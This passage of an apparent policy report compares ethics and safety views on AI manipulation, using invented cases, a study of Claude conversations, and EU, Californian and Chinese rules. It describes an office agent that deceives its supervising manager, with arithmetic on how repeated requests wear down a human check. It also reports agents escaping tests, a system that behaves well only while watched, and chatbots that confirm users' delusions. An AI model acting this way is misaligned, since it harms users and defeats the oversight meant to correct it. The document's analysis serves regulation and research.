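In case B, the pensioner and the young father are sent lies about a candidate, but voters who weren't sent them will also be governed by whoever wins. Damage to democratic choice therefore differs from the sum of injuries to individuals, because most of the people it affects were never targets. The Council of Europe's ministers and Stix and Maas all stress this harm, and Stix and Maas see it as a concern for both the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

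An advocate needs both experiments on opinion and evidence that a campaign reached enough people to affect a result. Damage to shared knowledge is even harder to detect. For example, people might stop believing accurate reports because they have seen so many fakes. Researchers could survey the same people for several years and compare places where AI-generated political material spread early with places where it spread late. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of television, social media and politicians who lie without using AI.

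### When the target is the safeguard

Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person who can say no, such as a manager who must approve a payment or an engineer who decides whether to stop a training run. If an AI system can manipulate that person, the safeguard fails even without a security breach. In case C, this concerns safety researchers much more than the money itself.

A supervisor doesn't have to be gullible for this to go wrong. Suppose she gives way to an improper request with probability *p*, and that an agent makes *n* requests, each independent of the others. The chance that she gives way at least once is

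1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If she resists 98 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.02, and the chance that she gives in at least once over 100 requests is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. This assumes that the requests are independent, which overstates the agent's chances, because a supervisor who catches one invented client will probably distrust the next and may switch the agent off. The danger is greater where many supervisors each see a few requests and don't tell each other what they find.

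Most of the evidence so far is about attempts at manipulation. In the AISI incident, for example, the software maintainer refused the agent's code. Both communities would learn much more from experiments that use real supervisors and realistic work, and that measure the rate of wrongful approvals.

### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

Lawsuits and incidents are poor guides to frequency because people report the worst cases. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

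They studied disempowerment, which overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or, when she asks it to write her public comment, it might write one that doesn't express her view.

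This definition concerns outcomes, so it misses part of the wrong to autonomy. The friends who secretly fill your feed with articles about calories don't disempower you, because your beliefs are accurate and you endorse your choice, but Susser and colleagues would say you still have a complaint. The definition also includes cases without manipulation, such as when a user demands and gets a script for every message to his girlfriend.

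To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows a person's real values or what they did next. It also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user coming back to express regret.

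| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are also averages, and they differ widely between subjects. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

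When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. It confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or that they were prophets, and rarely invented facts outright. Users tended to ask for confirmation, receive it and build on it. Other users sent messages Claude had written for them, then immediately regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

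In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when people had acted and regretted it. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the harm until its users noticed the consequences, a problem Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to pick out helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it preferred on 360 artificial prompts did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

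Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, for example, or people with ordinary complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the model improved.

All these figures are best treated as rough. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation that a human had not rated severe. The screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they could not follow someone who returned every night for months. They also warn that other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

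We can learn little from the study about the three invented cases. Claude is a general assistant, not a companion app like the one in case A, although some users treated it as a romantic partner. The screening excluded users with malicious intent, so it would have excluded the operator in case B. Consumer conversations don't include an employer's office agent like the one in case C. Anthropic controls the data, so outsiders can't check the counts. But the researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could repeat the work on its own records.

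### Who suffers, or how much is at stake?

Two people can accept all this evidence and still disagree about which harm is worst. Ethics researchers ask how a harm is distributed across a population. Children and people in crisis are less able to resist pressure or leave. Members of marginalised groups often had no say in how a company designed its system, and a new harm adds to the disadvantages they already face. Averages hide such harms. For example, a chatbot that mistreated 2 per cent of its simulated patients still passed the standard tests.

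Vulnerability is not confined to the young. The five people whose families claimed wrongful death in the cases against OpenAI were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the motion to coordinate those cases, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Safety researchers ask how many people a harm could reach, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the system can influence decisions that much else depends on. They reason that people can correct most mistakes as long as they remain in control, but not a mistake that takes that control away.

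Total harm and risk per user can rank the same chatbots differently. Suppose one chatbot injures 300 of its 30,000 users, all lonely teenagers, and another injures 3,000 of its 30 million adult users, equally badly. The second does ten times as much harm in total, but each user of the first runs 100 times the risk. A regulator who could investigate only one company would have to decide which measure matters more, and could not settle that with more data about the chatbots.

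Applied to the three cases, the two approaches produce opposite orders:

| Case | By who suffers | By scale, permanence and critical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A: companion chatbot and lonely teenager | First: a child, already isolated, from whose loneliness a company profits | Third: serious for her, but people can still correct the product |
| B: tailored lies to voters | Second: frightened people lose a fair choice, though most have other sources of information | Second: thousands of voters and a public office, but usually another election |
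| C: office agent and hesitant manager | Third: an adult at work, whose employer can probably absorb the loss | First: the agent defeats the check that was meant to stop it |

Small changes to the facts would alter these rankings. If the operator in case B aimed his lies at a minority community to keep its members from voting, many ethics researchers would rank that case first. If the companion chatbot mistreated 2 per cent of 10 million users, that would be 200,000 people, and a safety researcher could no longer treat case A as small.

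The disagreement over case C is harder to remove by changing the numbers. An improper payment does the least damage of the three harms, but a safety researcher ranks it first because of what the same behaviour might do with access to a power grid or a laboratory's own safety controls. An ethics researcher can object that this weighs a hypothetical victim against a girl who is losing sleep now. Real events show the same contrast. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its agents, while the families suing OpenAI are grieving.

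### Can one theory hold all four harms?

Some writers have tried to avoid this choice by connecting present harms to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe in a single event. In accumulative risk, smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh notes that people usually call these smaller harms ethical or social risks, so the harms the ethics community studies could lead to the kind of catastrophe the safety community fears.

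*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this might work: the smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some critical event sets off the collapse. That requires harms to arrive faster than society recovers from them. Suppose manipulation does *h* units of damage each month and a share *q* of all existing damage remains a month later. The total then approaches

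*h* + *qh* + *q*²*h* + … = *h*/(1 − *q*).

With *h* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, damage never exceeds 5 units, however long the manipulation continues. With *q* = 0.95, it approaches 20 units. If the threshold is 10 units, the society with *q* = 0.95 passes it in the fourteenth month, while the other never reaches it.

The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. If the shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up faded at a steady rate, between 68 and 83 per cent of the effect remained from one month to the next, which is closer to the society that recovers. But a changed opinion about one policy is mild damage. Lost trust in elections may fade much more slowly, and deaths are permanent. Nobody has measured *q* for a society or located the threshold.

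*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a more specific process, in which increasingly capable AI outcompetes people for roles in the economy, culture and other important systems. Once those systems no longer depend on people, people have less power to keep them in line with human values, and the loss may become permanent. Ordinary competition is enough to cause this, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

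This theory doesn't require manipulation either, which limits its use in a campaign against manipulation. A perfectly honest AI system that worked more cheaply than people would still displace them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in these teams let the AI make their value judgements, and the teams outperform people working alone, more and more important work may express values that its human authors don't hold. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from single conversations, many of them about romantic relationships, and doesn't show this happening across an economy.

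*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both theories, argues that accounts like these assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their theory needs only incremental advances. Still, an ethics researcher who expects progress to stall has little reason to accept the final step, and doesn't need it to object to what chatbots do today.

The theories do unite the communities over some policies. Kulveit and colleagues, like much of the ethics community, want comprehensive regulation, more data on AI's influence and stronger means for people to direct their institutions. They connect damage to democracy with loss of control particularly well, because a public that can no longer direct its government has lost some control, whether or not an AI system planned it.

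These two theories give less weight to individual injury, which counts towards an existential risk only as far as it contributes to the eventual collapse. This gives safety researchers a new reason to care about present harms, but it gives the ethics community no new reason and may lower the priority of harms that stay small. A chatbot that injured a few hundred lonely teenagers and left every institution intact would hardly matter under either theory, but the ethics community would still want it off the market.

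## Should rules limit what a model can do or how it is used?

To stop a chatbot from exploiting a teenager's guilt, a regulator can test the underlying model before anyone builds a product on it, or examine the product itself. A capability rule imposes a duty based on what a model can do, even if nobody has used it that way. A deployment rule imposes a duty or a ban based on how somebody designs, offers or uses a system. Governments regulate explosives in both ways. A quarry needs a licence to store explosives even if it never detonates any, and anyone who uses them to destroy a neighbour's property commits an offence, even with a licence.

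| | Capability rule | Deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a measured level of skill, or took so much computing power to train that regulators presume the skill | A system has a certain design, audience or use |
| Who has the duty | The model's developer | The company that sells or runs the product, and sometimes its professional users |
| Evidence needed | Tests of the model, often before release | The product's design, company records, complaints and signs of harm |
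| Typical failure | Misses a harmful product built on a weak model | Takes effect after people have suffered |

Safety researchers tend to prefer capability rules and ethics advocates tend to prefer deployment rules, though many people want both. Capability rules seldom ban a skill outright. The ones below require developers to measure the skill, add safeguards and sometimes delay a release, so a company can still lawfully sell an extremely persuasive model.

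### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Article 5 bans certain practices, and its first two bans concern manipulation. They have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets them, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding.

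Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
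4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition about marketing and use covers both the developer and any professional user. It excludes research and testing before a product's release, so a company may experiment with manipulative techniques in its laboratory. It also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the political operator in case B could not rely on this exemption because it does not cover professional or criminal activity.

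The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended this. It cites Carroll and colleagues on learning from training data. This interpretation covers the video platform whose recommender traps viewers in long series, which Susser and colleagues would not have called manipulation. The Commission exempts incidental behaviour if the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm.

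The ban can also protect people who notice an attempt to influence them, if they still cannot control or resist it, much as Barnhill's blatant guilt trip works on a dependent person. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam, and a system that detects when someone is testing it, behaves well until the test is over and then resumes its earlier behaviour. The second example is one of the safety community's own worries, which makes it surprising in an interpretation of what is mostly a consumer protection rule.

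Regulators judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by asking how it would probably affect an average member of the targeted group, a method borrowed from consumer law. They need not prove that anyone's behaviour actually changed. This method could miss a chatbot that mistreats only 2 per cent of its users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but the Commission also lets regulators consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

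### Why significant harm is the difficult condition

Most disputes are likely to be about harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and suggests weighing how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it lasts. Psychological harm can build up unnoticed, so regulators may count effects that accumulate. For example, the Commission thinks a companion app could cause significant harm if its emotional cues make people dependent on it and contribute to suicidal behaviour. An app that is appealing and keeps people engaged remains legal if it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

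Most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested fall between those two examples. An app that keeps a user chatting for an extra minute and a half has probably not caused significant harm. If it does so every night for a year to someone who is losing sleep, a regulator might find significant harm, but would have to show that the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

Article 5(1)(b) makes this easier for some victims. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators must still show significant harm, but not that the system appreciably impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision, because the law presumes that these groups are less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they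 stay, which is close to case A.

The girl in case A has this protection because she is fifteen. Loneliness alone would not be enough, because the Commission considers it something anyone may experience and not a specific social situation. A lonely man of forty would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

The bans do not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of people's ability to decide. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. A political chatbot that announces its purpose but gets almost a third of its claims wrong is harder to classify, because it is open but not accurate. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive configuration might get that many claims wrong.

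A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a companion-app company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000. Because these penalties are the highest in the Act, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

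### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The Act's capability rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their effects could spread through society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and can follow a code of practice to show that they have done so. The European Commission says that the code is voluntary and that its safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of companies.

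The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will make it possible to distort what people do or believe, as part of a strategy aimed at large populations or at the few people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

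This covers more methods than the ban but fewer kinds of victims. It can include open persuasion, and it does not require showing that a particular person was harmed. But it applies only when the target is a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker, so manipulating one lonely teenager would not count.

A developer that follows the code deals with manipulation in five steps:

1. It describes scenarios in which its model could enable harmful manipulation.
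2. It tests the model, including what it can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has on people.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. These must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. It decides, with a margin for error, whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model, and assesses it again before going ahead.

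A company might set a tier at "changes twice as many minds as a skilled human campaigner". A model that reached it would need safeguards, such as monitoring for mass political messaging, before release. The code lets the company choose the tier, but the company has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. A company that chose "ten times as many minds" might never need to act, and outsiders would struggle to prove that its figure was unreasonable.

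Samwald and colleagues also ask for tests by independent outsiders, who would have access to a version of the model with few safeguards. A developer can skip these tests if its model is similar to one already considered safe and scores no higher on relevant tests. This saves effort on minor variants, but a variant with the same skill could still be more inclined to manipulate. The code therefore withdraws the exemption if the developer knows of differences in the model's propensities that could materially increase the risk. But the developer may not know of such differences, since standard tests missed this kind of difference in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

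### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines for model developers go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. National authorities share responsibility for the bans with the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions new tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

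On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Constantin (2026, *AI must remain under human direction*) cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases.

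OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been under investigation yet. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, who said in November that the office had just sent both companies further questions and that investigations were a possible later step. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but she did not have an overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

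These inquiries concern agents that escaped from tests, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a manipulative chatbot. The newest bans address yet another harm. Since 2 December the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

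A rule in the Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would suit case A better. It would require companion apps open to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and many general chatbots would have the same duty. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees this as a shift from regulating what AI tells children to regulating how companies design it to interact with them. He also asks how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

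### Two companies, two decisions about persuasion

AI companies wrote their own capability rules before governments had any. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous skill. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, explaining that the framework was for severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. The company said it would handle those risks through its rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and work on wider social solutions.

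This is a reasonable argument for treating persuasion as a deployment problem, since a model's persuasiveness matters much less than who uses it on whom. But the controls on deployment then have to work. OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April 2025, and nine days later it began releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A persuasion test might not have caught this, because flattering people is different from being able to change their minds. But the product checks that were supposed to cover everything outside the framework did not include a test for sycophancy.

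Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its new critical capability level applies to a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that would lead to additional harm at severe scale. The company classifies this as misuse, so its concern is mainly with people like the operator in case B. It deals separately with models that might deceive their supervisors.

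Two months later, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, but in the company's own experiments the model steered people's imaginary investments far more effectively than written cards did. Both findings can be right because the threshold requires severe harm as well as influence. A company can therefore learn a lot about a model's power to influence people without triggering its own rule.

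### California and China

California's governor signed one law of each kind within two weeks in the autumn of 2025. SB 243 regulates how companion chatbots are deployed. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Injured users can sue for damages without waiting for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

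SB 243 does not forbid a chatbot from making someone feel guilty for leaving. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The girl in case A could chat for two hours, then stay another 50 minutes because the chatbot said it would be sad, without ever seeing a reminder.

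SB 53 is a capability rule for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk means a danger that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Those kinds include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control, but they do not include manipulation.

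The law requires a developer to report one kind of deception, in which a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in case C deceives a customer's manager over a payment, so its developer would not have to report it.

So California regulates both powerful models and companion chatbots without prohibiting manipulation by either. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address manipulation more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making addiction or psychological control a design goal. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users to unreasonable decisions. Services had to give users a reminder after two hours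 of continuous use and let them leave when they asked. That last requirement would prohibit many of the chatbot replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when their simulated users said goodbye.

Some people in the ethics community would hesitate to copy the draft. Alongside these protections, it prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, which would give a government that already restricts speech another means of doing so. It also asked providers to recognise users' emotional states and degree of dependence, which a company can hardly do without monitoring intimate conversations.

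### Which rules would catch the three cases?

| Instrument | A: companion chatbot and teenager | B: tailored lies to voters | C: agent and hesitant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Uncertain: a misled vote may not count as significant harm | Uncertain: the deception fits, but the loss may fall on a company |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Yes, on the same condition, and easier to prove | Only if the lies exploit old age or poverty, for example | No |
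| EU code of practice | Unlikely | Yes, for developers of the most advanced models | Partly, under loss of control |
| SB 243 | Covers the app but permits the guilt | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| China's rules, as drafted | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | No | Yes, if the harm could be severe | No, other levels apply |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No | No, usage rules apply instead | Not as persuasion |

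It is unclear whether the European ban covers Case B. The operator plainly uses deception to change votes, but the European Commission lists mainly harms to health and finances, and mentions wider social harm only as something that may compound them. A pensioner who is deceived into changing their vote has not obviously suffered harm to their health or finances. The Act separately treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, with duties such as risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027.

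No instrument fits case C well. Legislators usually expect a business to look after its own payments, and the capability rules are meant for far larger losses. A safety researcher would reply that an agent that would invent a client for a small payment might do the same when more is at stake, and that nobody is collecting reports of the small cases.

### What each approach does best

Deployment rules suit harms with identifiable victims. The girl in case A has a history of conversations and a company she can complain about, and her parents would not need to know how the model scored on a persuasion test. These rules also work for weak models. This matters because Williams and colleagues produced targeted manipulation in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is far too small for any of the capability rules above to cover.

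An invented comparison shows how a threshold can miss the worse product. Let *U* be the number of users, *v* the share who are vulnerable, *m* the share of those whom the product manipulates, and *s* the chance that manipulation seriously injures one of them. The expected number of injuries is

*U* × *v* × *m* × *s*.

- An advanced general assistant has 10 million users, of whom 2 per cent are vulnerable. It manipulates 0.1 per cent of those, and each faces a 2 per cent risk of injury: 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 4 injuries.
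- A companion app on a weak model has a million users, of whom 20 per cent are vulnerable. It manipulates 37 per cent of those, but is so clumsy that the risk is only 0.1 per cent: 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.001 = 74 injuries.

The app injures more than 18 times as many people as the assistant, even though its manipulation is 20 times less likely to injure each person it reaches. A test of skill measures only something like *s*, so it would flag the assistant rather than the app.

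Persuasive skill is also useful. A tutor has to change a pupil's mind about fractions, and a health service may want a chatbot that persuades people to stop smoking. The European Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit, and concludes that it would probably not break the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. A rule that capped persuasiveness would block this chatbot as well as fraudulent ones. Persuasive skill also varies by subject. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than the cards at changing minds about investments but not consistently better on health, so a regulator setting a single threshold would have to choose which subject to base it on.

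But deployment rules often take effect late. The European ban covers harm that is reasonably likely, so a regulator can in principle act before anyone is harmed, but without victims it is hard to show that a new product will probably cause serious psychological harm over several months. Some results also cannot be undone. A court can fine the operator in case B but will rarely order a new election, and no regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

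Capability rules can apply while the developer still has the only copy of a model. They can also cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells. The EU code, for example, covers development and use as well as release. This early coverage is decisive for a safety researcher, because an AI system that could talk its supervisors out of a safeguard would be dangerous as soon as the developer started using it, when a ban that exempts testing before release would not yet apply.

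But testing early also has a weakness, because other people can make a model more persuasive after its developer has finished testing, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small open model.

### Can a layered system do both jobs?

Each kind of rule works where the other fails, so the obvious answer is to have both. Developers would test their models before release, sellers would have to keep their products from exploiting users, and reports of harm would lead to better tests. The EU already connects the two kinds of rule to some extent. The code asks developers to keep gathering evidence after release, including user feedback and incident reports. The European Commission also expects companies that sell general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation, rather than leave the whole problem to whoever uses their systems.

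This answers the main complaint on each side. The ethics community gets a remedy for the girl in case A however advanced her chatbot is, and the safety community gets an assessment before release, without first identifying a victim like her. It leaves gaps between the two measures, especially for lonely adults who use chatbots built on weak models and for agents that deceive customers on a small scale.

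A layered system also needs people to run it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the code, 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. If each evaluation took four people (a number assumed for illustration), the unit could run nine at a time, or about 99 in a year of 220 working days. Each model must be evaluated for four risks, so the unit could cover roughly 25 models a year if its staff did nothing else. That might be enough for the most advanced models, but not for hundreds of companion apps as well, which is one reason the EU leaves many products to national authorities.

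Regulators have less attention to spare than their staff numbers suggest. In the autumn of 2026 the AI Office was busy with agents that had broken into other companies' systems, and any regulator would probably put that ahead of a chatbot that acts hurt when users say good night. Campaigners' attention is limited too. A small ethics group that wants to influence rules on both models and their use has to comment on technical risk tiers in Brussels and press national regulators to act on complaints. With two laws to bargain over, opponents can also offer to strengthen one in return for weakening the other.

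A rule based on how often a model manipulates people without being asked to might avoid some of this problem. Google DeepMind has already measured this rate in its conversations about policy. Legislators could require companies to measure it before releasing any system for companionship or for work with real authority, and to keep it below a published limit. The rule would apply early enough to satisfy safety researchers and cover models small enough to satisfy ethics advocates, without restricting honest AI tutors.

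Measuring how often a model manipulates users would still be imperfect. The language model that counted manipulative replies for Google DeepMind often erred on difficult examples, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A low average could also hide much worse results for a few users, so regulators would need separate results for minors and other vulnerable groups. The EU code already allows developers to include propensities in their risk tiers, but only alongside capabilities and only for the most advanced models.

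## What have joint campaigns against AI manipulation achieved?

Legislatures are unlikely to make companies measure how often their models manipulate people unless somebody campaigns for it. Groups from both communities have backed the same chatbot bills since 2025, but cooperation comes in three degrees. Co-signing means adding a name to a text that someone else wrote. In joint drafting, both sides agree on the wording together, which shows them where they disagree. In sustained joint work, they work together on several bills, share plans and staff, and decide in advance which concessions they would refuse. Co-signing takes little effort, so even a long list of signatures is weak evidence that two communities can work together.

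Most of the evidence comes from campaigns about companion chatbots and children.

### SB 243 and the groups that left

California's SB 243 began as a bill about manipulation. Its stated purpose was to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots" (California Legislature, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*, 2025). The document gives the example of chatbots that send absent users messages such as "I miss you" to make them feel guilty and come back.

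Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media for families, endorsed the bill on the day State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it, partly because it would restrict engagement tactics that harm minors. Megan Garcia also campaigned for it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

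On 4 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators weakened the bill. Three days later Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew the support of Tech Oversight California, a group critical of large technology companies. She objected that the amendments exempted video games and smart speakers, removed independent audits, and delayed companies' reports until July 2027. The amendments also reduced notices to users and protected children only if the operator actually knew their age, a condition she thought companies could easily ignore.

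*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support for SB 243. The pediatricians feared that parents would think their children were protected when they were not. Mothers Against Media Addiction stopped supporting the bill too. Several industry groups that had opposed it came round to it. The Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund, called it "practical, targeted, and workable".

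Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October. Garcia, a bereaved mother, praised California for "finally" acting, according to *Senators move to keep Big Tech's creepy companion bots away from kids*. Several child-safety groups, however, had disowned the law. Stix and Maas warned that an agreement can break down where the parties have not examined it. This one broke down over how much weakening to accept in return for a law. The dispute was about tactics and did not divide ethics groups from safety groups.

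### AB 1064 gains supporters and loses manipulation

Most of the groups that stopped supporting SB 243 put their effort into AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media sponsored. As it stood at the end of August 2025, the bill would have kept children away from chatbots that could foreseeably manipulate them into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment. It also covered systems that collect children's biometric data, give children social scores or assess their emotions (California Senate Rules Committee, *AB 1064*, 2025). The ethics community has long been concerned about this kind of profiling.

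Legislators removed most of this within weeks. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Senate dropped several provisions that had raised objections and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots that could encourage self-harm or violence, engage children in sexual conversations, or behave in similarly harmful ways. The official summary of the final bill does not mention manipulation. An industry lobbyist was still complaining to Lima-Strong about a restriction on chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, so part of the idea had survived. But legislators had removed the rules on biometrics and social scores, which is the kind of displacement the fifth test for a bridge issue is meant to detect.

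The bill gained supporters as it narrowed. The committee had listed seven on 29 August, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on human rights and the rule of law. By 8 September the bill had more than two dozen, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). The new supporters included the Tech Justice Law Project, which helps families sue chatbot companies, and Encode, a youth-led group that has worked on algorithmic bias and also co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. Two weeks later the bill had almost 70 supporters, and Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) lists the state's attorney general and Catholic conference among them.

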